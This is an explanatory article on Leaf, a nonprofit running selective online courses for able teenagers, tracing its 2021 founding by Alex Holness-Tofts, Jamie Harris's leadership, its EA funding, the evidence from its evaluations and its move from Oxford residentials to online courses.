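# Leaf, the UK programme for exceptional teenagers: its founding, Jamie Harris's role and its history since 2021

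## What is Leaf, and who founded it?

Leaf is a nonprofit that runs selective online courses for very able teenagers and encourages them to think about how they could do the most good with their abilities. It began in the United Kingdom in 2021 and is now a US charity with students in more than 30 countries. It runs four five-week courses. Students work through material in their own time, join a weekly discussion call, and complete problem sheets and projects. Three of the 2026 courses are The Mathematics of Morality, Biology for a Better Tomorrow, and Dilemmas and Dangers in AI. The fourth was History to Shape History in the winter, but by April Leaf (2026) was advertising Policy, Power, and Progress, which draws on history, philosophy, economics and law. Applicants answer questions about doing good and take a puzzle test. The winter courses had 368 students from 3,901 applicants. Families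 pay on a sliding scale that goes down to zero. Jonah Boucher now leads the organisation full-time. The nonprofit also houses Non-Trivial, a separate research programme for teenagers, according to Leaf's *Help us find and support the world's most talented*. These figures, like most of the evidence about Leaf, come from Leaf itself.

### Effective altruism and longtermism

Leaf grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Effective altruists ask, for example, which of two charities saves more lives for the same donation, or whether someone would do more good as a doctor or as a vaccine researcher, and they think such questions have better and worse answers. They also compare whole problems by asking how much harm each one does, how many people already work on it and how much difference one more person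 could make. Their usual priorities include global poverty, the treatment of farmed animals, pandemics and risks from AI.

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Its defenders argue that people born centuries from now matter as much as people alive today. There could be vastly more of them, and some present choices, especially those that affect the risk of human extinction, may determine whether they live at all. A stronger version holds that the value of what anyone does now depends mainly on its effects on the very long-run future. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the Centre for Effective Altruism, directed a foundation with a special interest in the stronger version. Critics doubt that anyone can predict effects that far ahead well enough to act on them.

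Both ideas shaped what Leaf taught, but teenagers could apply without having heard of either. Jamie Harris, who ran Leaf from 2022, described its 2023 summer programme as exploring aims such as "preventing human extinction or steering the course of history". In *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* (2023), he said he had advertised that programme and an online history course to "smart, curious, and ambitiously altruistic" teenagers. For transparency, Leaf discussed effective altruism on its "About" page, but not on the pages advertising the two programmes.

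### The founder

According to Jamie Harris's posts, Alex Holness-Tofts set up the first Leaf programme and later handed Leaf over to Harris. In *7 essays on Building a Better Future*, Harris (2022) thanked Holness-Tofts as the person "who set up the first Leaf programme". *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* (Harris, 2024) lists that programme in a table, dated July to October 2021 and marked "(Not me)". Harris added that he could not really comment on its aims because he had not set it up. His 2023 introduction to Leaf on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, can easily give the impression that he was the founder, because it describes Leaf as "organised by me", counts the 2021 programme among those "we" had run, and does not name anyone who came before him.

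MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*, a short biography from a training programme for AI safety researchers, states that Holness-Tofts "co-founded" Leaf but does not name a second founder. Harris, looking back in 2025, wrote of "the founder", in the singular. Holness-Tofts may have had a partner whom neither account identifies, but neither indicates that it was Harris.

Before he came to the project, Holness-Tofts co-wrote the original curriculum for the effective altruism movement's introductory programme, a course of readings and discussions for newcomers. He has since worked mostly on AI safety. He built a headhunting product at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, led strategy and operations for a £30 million alignment research fund at the UK AI Security Institute, and co-founded a research nonprofit called Resolution.

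Harris's funding for Leaf came from the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which makes grants to projects that support the effective altruism community. *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) reports two grants to him. The first, of $37,800, paid six months' salary for "high-fidelity EA outreach to talented 16-18 year olds in the UK". In the movement, "high-fidelity" means conveying ideas in enough depth that they aren't distorted. Two months later, the fund added $41,257 to expand and improve the October course, which it described as a course on longtermism.

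The fund managers listed the two grants, which totalled $79,057, first among the highlights of a $1.7 million round. They said they remained excited about "careful experiments" with younger audiences and thought Holness-Tofts an excellent fit, citing his experience and his part in the curriculum. They were keeping their write-ups short to save time, and Buck Shlegeris, who assessed both applications, gave his reasons in a sentence. It would be a mistake to read much more into the award, because the fund accepted 71% of the applications it considered in the period, a rate that its managers themselves thought high at first glance. Still, the grants were large for a first attempt. If all the money went on the pilot and the months of preparation, the fund spent about $5,000 on each teenager who attended.

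### The October 2021 pilot

The pilot, Building a Better Future, was a free eight-day residential programme. It offered "bright and curious" 16 to 18 year olds a chance to explore ideas and methods for helping others, along with opportunities to do so.

Holness-Tofts's team recruited by writing to schools that had never heard of them. By Harris's account, they contacted about 200 schools, with no track record and a bare website illustrated with stock photographs. About 70 teenagers applied, and the team accepted 16. Harris concluded that cold outreach could bring in very good applicants if the organisers approached enough places, but he published no scores or grades for the 2021 group to support his judgment of their quality.

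His two accounts of attendance differ slightly. In June 2022 he put the number of participants at 15. In 2024 he wrote that all 16 came, which surprised him because he had expected about half to drop out, as often happens with free events. He doesn't explain the difference in either post.

At the end of the week the organisers invited everyone to enter an essay competition, which was Holness-Tofts's idea. Seven did, and a couple more began essays that they hoped to finish later. Leaf had suggested topics, but most entrants modified them or proposed their own, which Harris took as a sign that they were following their own interests rather than deferring to the staff. The subjects were about what one would expect from a course on longtermism. One entrant estimated the value of all space tourism in the year 2100, and another asked how feasible long-range forecasting is. Two others wrote about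 whether natural hazards could end humanity and what survivors would need to rebuild civilisation. A fifth presented case studies of successful environmental cooperation between countries, and a sixth proposed using simulations to align the values of an artificial general intelligence with human ones. The seventh wrote about how bias affects work on AI and on "moral circle expansion", the widening of the set of beings whose interests people take into account.

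The judges marked each essay out of five on five criteria, where a three stood for the median post by a median salaried researcher at an organisation such as Rethink Priorities, a think tank close to the movement. All seven essays averaged at least two, but none quite averaged three. All seven won prizes because the judges thought they showed potential for strong work later. That is a respectable result for school students writing in their own time, though the marks were rough impressions and the markers included Holness-Tofts, who had run the course. There are no essays from before the week to compare, so the marks are better evidence of whom Leaf had selected than of what the students learned in eight days.

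The other person Harris credited by name is Charlotte Darnell, whom he thanked in 2022 for helping to organise and manage both Leaf and the competition. He did not say when she started. Her Centre for Effective Altruism staff profile, *Charlotte Darnell*, dates from a later job on its community health team. It lists "UK high school outreach" among her earlier projects but does not mention Leaf. If Holness-Tofts founded Leaf with someone else, Darnell is the obvious person to ask about, but no one has described her as a co-founder.

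### Harris before Leaf

Harris took a first-class degree in history at Oxford, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Jamie Harris*, and then taught full-time for three years. While teaching, he ran a local group, Effective Animal Altruism London, and kept a research blog. He also volunteered for several animal organisations, including Faunalytics, which does research for animal advocates. In a July 2025 post about his career, Harris wrote that this unpaid work helped him get his first job in the field. He was already interested in work with teenagers, and contributed to a collection of reports, compiled by Catherine Low, on projects that had introduced effective altruism to school students aged 13 to 18.

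That first job was as a researcher at Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies social and technological change. Harris's EA Forum profile, *Jamie_Harris*, lists posts from those years on what advocates can learn from the US prisoners' rights movement and from fair trade. Other posts cover how far anyone can change the course of history and whether artificial minds might one day be sentient.

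He also co-founded Animal Advocacy Careers, a nonprofit that helps people find work where they can do the most for animals. It trained the staff of advocacy organisations, ran workshops and an online course, and gave one-to-one careers advice. Harris was also a researcher there, and in a talk, *Maximize your impact for animals*, he described working on its "skills profiles", guides that gather advice and research on particular types of career. The charity came out of Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator that helps people start new charities, and in 2023 Harris called it "CE-incubated". In 2025, though, he wrote that the incubator had offered him a place on its programme, that he had not taken it, and that he had co-founded the charity afterwards.

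Animal Advocacy Careers tested its own services with randomised trials, which is unusual for a small charity. Harris posted the results, *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions*, in late September 2021, shortly before Leaf's pilot. One trial tested an online course of about nine weeks, and the other tested a careers call of about an hour. In each, the charity invited a random half of the applicants to take part and turned down the other half. Six months after they applied, it surveyed both groups on four measures, including attitudes and changes in career plans. It had registered both designs in advance.

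| | Online course | One-to-one call |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 321 | 134 |
| Invited to take part | 161 | 68 |
| Took part | 120 completed at least a tenth; 42 completed all of it | 62 had a call |
| Staff time to set up and run | about 10 weeks | about 15 weeks |

Animal Advocacy Careers read the results as tentative evidence that both services helped, though neither seemed to change attitudes. Its best guess was that a call helped each person slightly more than the course did. But the course took less than a third as much staff time per applicant, and adding a student took almost no extra staff time, whereas each extra call took about two hours. On balance, the charity guessed that the course was slightly better value.

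The evidence for any effect was weak. Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data by other methods and found effects of similar size, but none were statistically significant. A more serious problem was that more people in the control groups than in the treated groups failed to answer the second survey. If the applicants the charity had turned away kept answering only when their careers were going badly, for example, the treated group would look better for reasons unrelated to the course. A commenter who had discussed the analysis with the team thought that, because of this problem, no one could be confident either service had worked, or say much about which worked better. Harris replied that he agreed with much of this and that the uneven drop-out was a substantial problem. The charity had also compared people's jobs on LinkedIn, which doesn't depend on who answers a survey, and found the results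 promising, but it had followed them for only 7.5 to 13 months.

### The handover in 2022

Holness-Tofts commented on drafts of that write-up, so he and Harris were reading each other's work by September 2021 at the latest. Harris did not organise the pilot a few weeks later, as his "(Not me)" and his reference to "the previous team" show, but the sources do not say whether he advised on it or attended it. In his 2025 post he wrote that his time with Leaf began with "advising the founder, unpaid", before the chance came up to work on it himself, but he did not say when the advising started. His surprise at the attendance, and at how bright and engaged the students seemed, suggests that he followed the pilot closely, but he could have learned both things from Holness-Tofts afterwards.

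Harris took over in 2022, in a role that Leaf never advertised. He does not explain in his posts why Holness-Tofts gave it up. In 2024 he wrote briefly that he took the role because the pilot had gone better than he expected and because running Leaf was plausibly his "comparative advantage", the work he was relatively best placed to do, given his experience in teaching and in "talent search / community building". He did not mention the trials at Animal Advocacy Careers, and he has not credited them with Leaf's later decision to move its teaching online. From February 2022 he prepared a second Building a Better Future for that August, intending partly to repeat what had worked, "without doing anything too ambitious".

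## Why reach exceptional teenagers before university?

Able teenagers make choices well before university that affect how much good they can do. They choose subjects and courses, apply for internships, begin projects, and decide which of the world's problems to read about. In 2024, Harris based his case for Leaf on these early choices. He argued that schools reward clever pupils for getting into university and demonstrating their intelligence, but hardly help them work out how to use it for others. Meanwhile, many of the most pressing problems are short of talented applicants and entrepreneurs. Without encouragement to look further, a clever student tends to drift into a career that their family suggests or that carries status, or towards whichever problem is most in the news. Reaching that student early enough may change their degree, then their first job, and eventually their whole career.

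In a later funding appeal, Leaf called each link in this chain "a bet or assumption". One is that Leaf can improve on the advice a bright sixteen-year-old already gets. Harris thought the early choices important enough to lower the minimum age from 16 to 15, so that pupils could take part while choosing their A-levels, though most participants have been 16 or 17. Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, was less sure that effective altruism had much to tell people of that age. In a comment on Buck Shlegeris's essay *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* (2020), he said that the standard advice (go to a prestigious university, take quantitative subjects, do internships) is already sound and widely known. Effective altruists have more unusual things to say about which cause to work on, but most people face that question later. Another commenter listed advice that pupils might not hear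 elsewhere, such as studying economics or thinking hard about how much difference one more doctor makes. Todd agreed that this was useful but expected smaller gains from it. He also saw value in having four more years to think about causes.

Harris also assumes that schools leave a gap. They may well, but Leaf has recruited by appealing to the incentives he criticises. In an early 2024 advert for its course *Dilemmas and dangers in AI*, Leaf told students that the course would "boost your UCAS/CV!" (UCAS handles British university applications) and came with help for Oxbridge interviews. That is a sensible way to attract ambitious pupils, but it makes it harder to tell who joined for altruistic reasons.

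The shortage of talent is also disputed. In a 2024 discussion of how organisations bring people into effective altruism, one commenter argued that plenty of effective altruists were already competing for few paid jobs, and that a lack of money was often the bigger constraint. The objection is weaker against Harris's version of the claim, which includes entrepreneurs and people who would work outside the movement's organisations. But more able 22-year-olds will help only if someone can employ them or fund what they start.

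Finally, any change has to last. While hiring staff for the 2023 summer programme, Harris said he had two main uncertainties. One was whether Leaf could encourage long-term engagement with the question of how to do the most good. The other was whether it could get truly exceptional people "in the room", and he thought he was making good progress on that.

### The funder's reasons

The EA Infrastructure Fund funded work with teenagers before it funded Leaf. In spring 2021 it gave $41,868 to Zakee Ulhaq, who planned an introductory course for pupils he could reach through a tutoring business, most of them with grades in about the top 1%. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) cites unpublished survey data showing that, among highly engaged members who had discovered the movement in the previous few years, about a quarter had first heard of it at 18 or younger. Few people had tried working with this age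 group, so the fund's managers expected to learn a lot from a project that took the risks seriously, and a success could lead to many more. Daniel and colleagues continued this policy later that year when they wrote of "careful experiments" with younger audiences.

Shlegeris, who assessed both Ulhaq's and Holness-Tofts's applications, had argued for such work in his 2020 essay. He wrote that people seemed harder to recruit as they got older, and that teenagers had more free time and fewer organisations competing for it. At a small workshop he ran for fairly new longtermists, about two-thirds raised their hands when asked if they had heard of effective altruism before 18. He also estimated how much value is lost because younger recruits start work later. If work done a year later is worth 10% less, then recruiting someone four years younger is worth 0.9⁴, or about 66%, as much. Recruiting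 school pupils would have to be about a third cheaper to make up for that. He guessed that 35% cheaper was plausible.

The movement's own survey gives weaker support for reaching people early. Todd reported that its most engaged respondents had first heard of effective altruism at a median age of 22. According to David Moss, who analysed the data, fewer than 5% of all respondents had heard of it before 18. Engagement was highest among those who got involved at 20. People who started at 17 were about as engaged as those who started at 22 or 23. Those who started at 15 or 16 were slightly less engaged, but there were too few of them to be confident. The data therefore don't show much advantage in an early start, though they don't suggest that it puts people off. The fund's "quarter" also includes 18-year-olds, some of whom were already at university.

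### Earlier attempts in schools

The best-documented earlier attempt was Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC), which launched in 2016. In 2018 its instructors gave 106 workshops to 2,580 participants, mostly in high schools around Vancouver. More than half attended a single session of about 80 minutes, in which they compared several charities, chose one to receive a donation, and heard an overview of the movement's main ideas.

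Teachers liked it, and a quarter of the schools SHIC contacted booked a workshop. Surveys before and after showed small improvements in knowledge and attitudes, though students may have written what they thought the instructors wanted to read. To find out who would come back for more, SHIC sent 508 invitations to advanced workshops. Seventeen students expressed interest, five came to the first workshop, and two of those came to the second. Bullock and Low, in *SHIC Will Suspend Outreach Operations* (2019), concluded that busy pupils, poor follow-up methods and weaker interest than the surveys implied had probably all contributed. One reader objected that SHIC had failed to measure an effect, which is different from having none, but most other commenters praised the team for stopping or for publishing its results.

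Two months later, in *High school EA outreach* (2019), the collection to which Harris contributed, Catherine Low compared SHIC's results with those of other projects. Brenton Mayer of 80,000 Hours calculated that more than five years of full-time work across the projects had led three students to join university groups or change career plans when they otherwise would not have. Another 10 to 20 had cut down on meat or started fundraisers, and the projects had raised less than $20,000 for recommended charities. Mayer thought these results were poor compared with those of running a university group.

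Low suggested attracting highly promising students with a strong brand, then working with them for longer in something like a fellowship. Shlegeris came to a similar view. He argued that talks to a few hundred unselected undergraduates would also have disappointed people, and that a fairer comparison was with SPARC and ESPR, summer camps that recruit teenagers with evidence of talent in maths and science. Leaf's pilot fitted this advice fairly closely, apart from the brand, so SHIC's results are weak evidence against Leaf. But SHIC's sessions also met with plenty of enthusiasm, so its results are a good reason not to rely on enthusiasm during sessions as evidence that a programme works.

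### Would they have found the ideas anyway?

If the teenagers Leaf selects would have come across effective altruism at university anyway, Leaf gives them at most a few years' head start. In his November 2023 survey, Harris asked people offered places on two of that year's programmes whether they had heard the term "effective altruism" before hearing about the programme. Of the 120 who responded, 63 said yes. They described in their own words how they had come across it, and Harris sorted their answers twice, first by one main source for each person and then by every source mentioned.

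| How they heard of effective altruism | Main source | Mentioned at all |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf, earlier or indirectly | 14 (22%) | 18 (29%) |
| Non-Trivial | 7 (11%) | 8 (13%) |
| A class or teacher at school | 5 (8%) | 9 (14%) |
| A school or extracurricular club | 4 (6%) | 9 (14%) |
| The philosopher Peter Singer | 4 (6%) | 6 (10%) |
| A friend | 3 (5%) | 13 (21%) |
| YouTube or a TED talk | 3 (5%) | 8 (13%) |
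| 80,000 Hours | 1 (2%) | 3 (5%) |
| No usable answer | 13 (21%) | 9 (14%) |

Harris was surprised that the ideas had reached so many teachers and classes. He also thought the share who had heard the term was more than double what he would expect in the general population. On his first count, excluding those who heard through Leaf and those without a usable answer, 36 of the 120 (30%) had found the ideas by another route. Many of them had gone on to read more for themselves.

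These numbers are weak evidence. Harris categorised the answers informally, and he suspected that many people without a usable answer had misread the question. A researcher who had run larger surveys on the subject noted in the comments to *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* that 7 people out of 63 is compatible with a true figure from about 5% to 21%. Harris advised readers not to change their beliefs much.

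By winter 2026, Leaf was asking about recent contact instead. Half of its Finalists, the applicants accepted to a facilitated course, reported no contact in the previous three months with 80,000 Hours, Non-Trivial, effective altruism or the blog Astral Codex Ten. Only 6.4% reported more than 10 hours with these or similar sources. Leaf was evidently reaching some teenagers who weren't already deeply involved in effective altruism. But the other half had had some contact, and a student with none at 16 might still have joined a university group at 19 without Leaf. To find out, someone would have to follow similar students who didn't take a course.

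### Influence and candour

Some people in the movement dislike the idea of recruiting teenagers. Joey Savoie, a co-founder of the incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, wrote in *Joey's quick takes* (2024) that targeting anyone under 20 "always makes me cringe". He felt it was "a bit like targeting the young/naive", which ideas this good shouldn't need. He added that he would himself have benefited from hearing them as a teenager.

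A former ESPR student, commenting on Shlegeris's essay, had a similar worry: school pupils are more impressionable, especially around adults they respect. The student's own experience of the camp had been "incredibly positive", but others had had bad ones. Someone replied that teenagers will absorb somebody's values anyway, so effective altruists might as well offer theirs with care. The response was that effective altruists' values are "both more totalizing and a stronger attractor state than most counterfactuals", meaning that they require more of a person than most ideas a teenager meets and are harder to leave.

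Peter Hurford, who had thought a good deal about SHIC, wrote that "good students" work hard to please authority figures and may enthusiastically endorse views they don't hold very strongly. This is his most important point for Leaf, which selects good students and relies heavily on what they report. But some teenagers do push back. A former SHIC ambassador recalled thirteen- or fourteen-year-olds objecting that if they ate less meat, it would just get cheaper and others would eat more.

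Openness matters more when the audience is this young, since pupils and parents can't weigh an influence they don't know about. SHIC mostly avoided the term "effective altruism" in its workshops, which one reader called "mildly dishonest". Leaf has been more open, but in 2023 a reader had to look beyond the programme pages to learn of its connection to effective altruism. In its 2024 AI advert, Leaf named existential risks plainly but mentioned effective altruism only as the subject of a podcast by former students, who were also to examine its limitations. In the 2026 flyer it sent to schools, Leaf offers to help students connect "their academic talents to solving global problems" and doesn't mention the movement.

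The effective altruism movement's own website, by contrast, lists *Leaf Summer 2026* under the cause area "Building effective altruism", with "Direct/increased engagement with EA" among its routes to impact. The site's editors, rather than Leaf, may have chosen those labels, and a course on biology or policy does contain a lot besides effective altruism. Still, Leaf could easily add a sentence about this connection to the flyer, and a parent would probably want to read it.

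Applying can also introduce teenagers to other organisations. Leaf's winter 2026 application process generated about 7,000 newsletter subscriptions for six partners, including 80,000 Hours and the Center for AI Safety. Leaf estimated that these subscriptions were worth $32,000 to $75,000 to the partners.

### Heavy subjects and safeguarding

Harris reported anecdotal signs that some known risks of working with school pupils had arisen at the 2022 residential, including "some evidence of overwhelmingness". He didn't say how many students felt overwhelmed, or whether the subjects or the pace of the week had caused it.

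The subjects are heavy. One unit of the online AI course that Leaf built opens with the lesson "Could AI wipe out humanity?" and moves on to whether it could happen this century. The next unit begins with "You can help deal with the dangers of AI", and later lessons cover careers, degrees and ways to help without learning to code. An earlier lesson gives advice on engaging with the content. Giving frightened students something to do seems sensible, though it could also leave a sixteen-year-old feeling responsible for preventing extinction. Contributors to Low's collection had found that discussing extinction was more likely to reassure pupils than to disturb them, because many began by thinking it far more probable than experts do. But they were running school sessions, while Leaf's students in 2022 spent a week immersed in the subject.

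Shlegeris had briefly listed the abuse of minors at in-person events as his last point. A commenter objected that the risk deserved much more attention, because ESPR, one of the two programmes he gave as good examples, had failed to safeguard students from a helper later credibly accused of serious abuse. An organisation that helped run the camp said it did not believe any student had been harmed. In *Running an EA outreach project involving high school* (2021), the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team asked everyone planning such programmes to contact it for advice. The team thought the risks were worth tracking and reducing, but not normally a reason to delay or shrink a project.

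For the 2023 residential, Harris recruited a Safeguarding Lead to keep participants "safe, happy, and healthy", and gave the facilitators safeguarding duties as well. Leaf still had a Safeguarding Lead, Claire MacDonald, when it appealed for funds after the 2024 courses. The appeal listed "No major disasters!" among Leaf's ten leading achievements, but didn't define a major disaster or count smaller incidents. Moving online removed the dangers of a shared building, though adults and minors still meet on calls.

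### Puzzle tests and the long wait

Leaf says its questions and puzzle test select for talent, agency, altruism and honesty. It reports that the median Fellow in summer 2024, when Fellows were the most selective tier, scored at the 95th percentile on a test of general mental ability. Finalists in winter 2026 averaged the 91st. Both figures compare the teenagers with adults who took the test during its development, so they don't show how the teenagers rank among people their own age.

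A puzzle test can identify clever pupils at schools Leaf has never heard of, but it doesn't measure altruism, and applicants can guess what a good answer about helping others looks like. SHIC's organisers had seen no clear link between a school's ranking and its pupils' interest in their workshops, though they thought pupils at elite schools would be better placed to act on the ideas later. Leaf's best answer to concerns about fairness is the mix of people it selects. About half of the 2024 Fellows were female, and two-thirds chose an ethnicity other than white. That year Leaf also let every eligible applicant work through the material as an Independent Learner, which reduced the effect of a low score.

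Even if Leaf picks the right people, it won't know for years. Savoie also objected that people so young have plenty of time to lose interest before they make a real difference, and Hurford thought keeping them engaged through university would be among the hardest parts. Evidence from the camps has been slow to arrive. In 2020 a commenter could think of nobody in the UK or Europe who had come through SPARC, its European offshoot or SHIC and now worked full-time on effective altruism. Others replied that at least a couple of alumni worked at an Oxford research institute, and that most of the European students, the first of whom attended in 2016, should still be studying. Leaf's most rigorous follow-up, in 2023, covered only three months. Participants in the 2021 pilot who went straight to university would have been finishing three-year degrees in 2025 or 2026.

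## How and why did the programmes move from residential weeks to online courses?

Leaf ran three residential weeks between 2021 and 2023 and has taught online since. Harris gave up residentials after a follow-up study suggested that the last one had changed participants less than he had hoped, given what it cost. Online courses were much cheaper, but few teenagers applied at first, and in late 2023 Harris was looking for other jobs. Then three online courses in early 2024 drew 1,563 applications, twice as many as any earlier programme. The application numbers below come from Harris's 2024 review of his pilots.

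| Programme | Format | Applications | What Harris did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a Better Future, August 2022 | Eight-day residential | 174 | Tested cheaper programmes online |
| First online programmes, March 2023 | Online, on choosing a degree or on world problems | 138 | Used them to find people for the next residential |
| Changemakers Fellowship, August 2023 | One-week residential, then mentoring | 755 | Stopped residentials after the follow-up study |
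| History to Shape History, November 2023 | Five-week online course | 153 | Repeated it alongside two new courses |
| Mathematics, AI and history, March 2024 | Three online courses | 1,563 | Planned to expand |

### The 2022 residential

The second Building a Better Future took place at Lady Margaret Hall, an Oxford college. It was free, like the pilot, and Harris hoped to make it slightly larger. One participant described the week in a school magazine article, *SG in the Summer*. The students looked at animal welfare and at existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term prospects. They also learned how effective altruists compare problems, by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Afterwards the writer joined the effective altruism community and in September volunteered at EAGxBerlin, a conference for more than 800 people, as one of the youngest there.

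Harris reported a few unexpected forms of engagement straight after the programme, including an excellent result from one student within a month. Participants also seemed to have changed their views about which problems mattered most. But Harris found their engagement disappointing over the longer term.

He had also hoped for more applicants. Emailing schools that had never heard of Leaf had worked well enough for a pilot with 16 places, but it didn't scale as he had expected. The students were very strong. According to *Staff and mentors needed for Leaf* (Harris, 2023), 36% of them had the top grade in every GCSE, the exams pupils in England take at 16, compared with 0.6% nationally.

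Harris decided to try something cheaper. Money was getting tighter across the movement because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, had collapsed in November 2022. In a report on the EA Infrastructure Fund's grants, Barnes and Zhang (2023) described the fund as "significantly funding constrained". It had approved 51% of the applications it evaluated in 2022, but only 43% in the first five months of 2023. Explaining a grant to an online group, they wrote that such groups cost much less to run and that the savings probably outweighed what people lost by not meeting in person. Leaf depended on this fund, so the shortage may have influenced Harris, but he doesn't give it as a reason for moving online.

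### First attempts online

Harris used the online programmes of March 2023 to find out whether he could achieve "a large fraction of the value for a lower cost". He tested two approaches. One was to help students choose a university and a degree, and the other was to go straight to the world's most pressing problems and how to tackle them.

The 138 applicants were about as good as those for the 2022 residential. Help with choosing a degree appealed to them less than Harris had expected, even though most were about to make that choice. He did conclude that it affected which degrees students chose, but he published no numbers.

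At this stage Harris still saw the online programmes partly as a way to improve the residentials. After a few weeks of online work, he could see which students were promising and which kept turning up, and offer the best of them a place at a residential in Oxford. In May 2023 he described a longer-term plan in which several online programmes and competitions would supply students for one exceptional residential group.

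### The Changemakers Fellowship

The 2023 residential, renamed the Changemakers Fellowship, ran from 19 to 27 August at Wycliffe Hall, Oxford. Leaf paid for everything, including travel, and looked for students with mostly 8s and 9s at GCSE, according to *Leaf Changemakers Fellowship*, Next Steps South West's listing for pupils in the south-west of England. The first-round application took ten minutes.

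Harris tried to do more for each participant without spending much more. Students related the subjects they hoped to study at university to problems such as poverty, climate change and risks from AI. They had time to work on their own projects with help from staff, and Leaf promised each of them a mentor afterwards. Leaf received 755 applications for about 50 places. This was more than four times the number of applications in 2022, and Harris thought their quality had improved too.

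The residential programme took a lot of people to run. Harris advertised for 8 to 20 counsellors, 6 to 12 facilitators, a safeguarding lead and an operations lead, a total of 16 to 34 adults for about 50 teenagers. Some counsellors would be there partly for their own development, and not all of them were paid. Still, in a comment under the advert, he called such programmes "time-consuming and expensive" and asked whether they were worth it.

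### The follow-up study

Three months after the residential, Harris and Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, compared the applicants Leaf had accepted with those it had narrowly rejected. They controlled statistically for differences between the two groups.

Comparing accepted students with rejected applicants is a much better test than a satisfaction survey. Most bright teenagers would enjoy a free week in Oxford with others like them, whether or not it changed what they did next. Asking them if their plans have changed is only slightly better, because many 17-year-olds in the UK are finishing their university applications that autumn and would be changing their plans anyway, but so would the rejected applicants. Suppose 40% of the accepted students and 35% of the rejected ones changed their plans. If you surveyed only the participants, the residential would seem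 to explain the whole 40%, when the difference it made was probably nearer five percentage points.

Harris called the study an experiment, but Leaf didn't assign places at random, so some bias remains. It chose the students who seemed most promising, and they might have gone on to do more than the rejected applicants even without the residential. Statistical controls can correct for measured differences, such as exam grades, but not for extra motivation that only a careful reader of the applications would notice. Rejected applicants also have less reason to answer a survey, which could make the groups differ further. Harris knew this problem from the trials at Animal Advocacy Careers, but those had allocated places at random. Leaf could have done the same among borderline applicants.

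The study found "some evidence of positive changes", but Harris thought there should have been more, given the expense. Some of his changes to the format had helped a bit, and others had made the programme worse. Overall, it seemed to have benefited each participant less than the 2022 residential had. He guessed that it was about a third as cost-effective, even though Leaf had more experience and he had spent more time on it. After seeing the survey results, he stopped planning residentials indefinitely.

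Harris has not published the figures. His posts on the EA Forum up to March 2026 don't give the size of any effect, or even how many people answered the survey. In November 2023, in *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA*, he offered to explain, if readers were interested, why he was giving residentials a lower priority, but he did not go on to post an explanation. The details are in a 50-page internal document that he offered to share on request. He told one commenter that he couldn't make everything in it public and didn't want to spend the time needed to produce a version he could.

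Without the figures, it is hard to say how disappointing the result was. Most of the likely biases would have made the residential look better than it was, so a disappointing result is easier to believe than a good one would have been. But a study of about 50 participants can easily miss a moderate effect. The "third" is even less reliable, because Harris had evaluated the 2022 programme less rigorously, and a more rigorous test would probably have lowered his estimate even if the two residentials had been equally good.

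Harris later observed that some of the most promising Changemakers had already come through Leaf's online programmes or Non-Trivial, and he concluded that they had gained comparable value from those. This may matter more than the ratio. If he was right, the residential had less to add for the students Leaf most wanted, and Leaf could have found and helped them for much less money.

### A history course and a low point

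Harris tried something else without waiting for the survey. He had raised money for in-person weekend programmes, each starting from a school subject. He then moved them online, because the programmes in March had gone relatively well and student feedback suggested that meeting in person wouldn't attract enough extra demand to justify the cost. The first course, History to Shape History, ran for five weeks in November 2023. It was for history students and was about how the lessons of the past could help steer humanity onto a better path.

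Only 153 people applied, about a fifth as many as for the Changemakers Fellowship. Harris tried paid adverts, mostly on Instagram, but they did badly, partly because of technical problems with his account. He suspected that adverts work much better for programmes that offer teenagers money. With so few applicants, Leaf had to be less selective. 43% of applicants were offered a place and returned a consent form, compared with 7% for the residential.

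The online course's results were better than its recruitment. Students reported changes to their university and career plans after five weeks about as often as the Changemakers had, at a much lower cost. They also reported larger increases in their interest in effective altruism and in their support for positively influencing the long-term future, but they had more room to change. *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* records that 41% of those who returned the form had heard of effective altruism before they came across the programme, against 67% for the residential.

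Harris wrote that he felt pessimistic about Leaf's prospects at this point. He applied for several other jobs while continuing to plan Leaf's next steps.

In December he also began a small trial of online work experience, mainly for former Changemakers. He found organisations easily, getting six sign-ups from a form he posted in the Charity Entrepreneurship Slack workspace and two more by writing to about five other organisations. Starting the placements was harder. Six students were matched with five organisations, and by May 2024 one placement had clearly worked for both sides. Another seemed to have burdened the organisation slightly more than it helped, a third had paused or stopped early, and a fourth had never begun. The fifth organisation was only just starting with the remaining two students. Harris thought these delays would make it hard to run placements for a whole group at once.

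### The recovery in early 2024

Harris was surprised that so few people had applied for the history course, and suspected that a new one might do better. In early 2024 he ran the history course again, along with two others. The Mathematics of Morality, on how quantitative reasoning can inform ethical decisions, was also subject-specific. Dilemmas and Dangers in AI was cause-specific, so he could compare the two approaches directly. The AI course ran from 24 February to 31 March, and Leaf advertised tutorials and talks by people working on existential risks from AI.

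Harris attributed the jump in applications to a better product, a better website and a former student's TikTok video that got 100,000 views. He didn't estimate how much each contributed. If the video caused most of the increase, Leaf couldn't count on a similar jump again.

The mathematics course had about five times as many applications as the AI course and ten times as many as the history course. These rounded multiples imply that roughly 1,200 of the 1,563 applications were for mathematics, 240 for AI and 120 for history. The estimates fit Harris's remark that history attracted fewer applicants than it had in the autumn. Some people who would otherwise have applied for history may have chosen mathematics.

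Harris wrote that the result had restored his optimism about subject-specific courses. It is good evidence for the mathematics course, but history was also subject-specific and attracted about half as many people as AI did. Mathematics is the most popular A-level in England, and Harris doesn't say which course the TikTok video promoted, so the gap between the courses may be partly due to audience size and luck.

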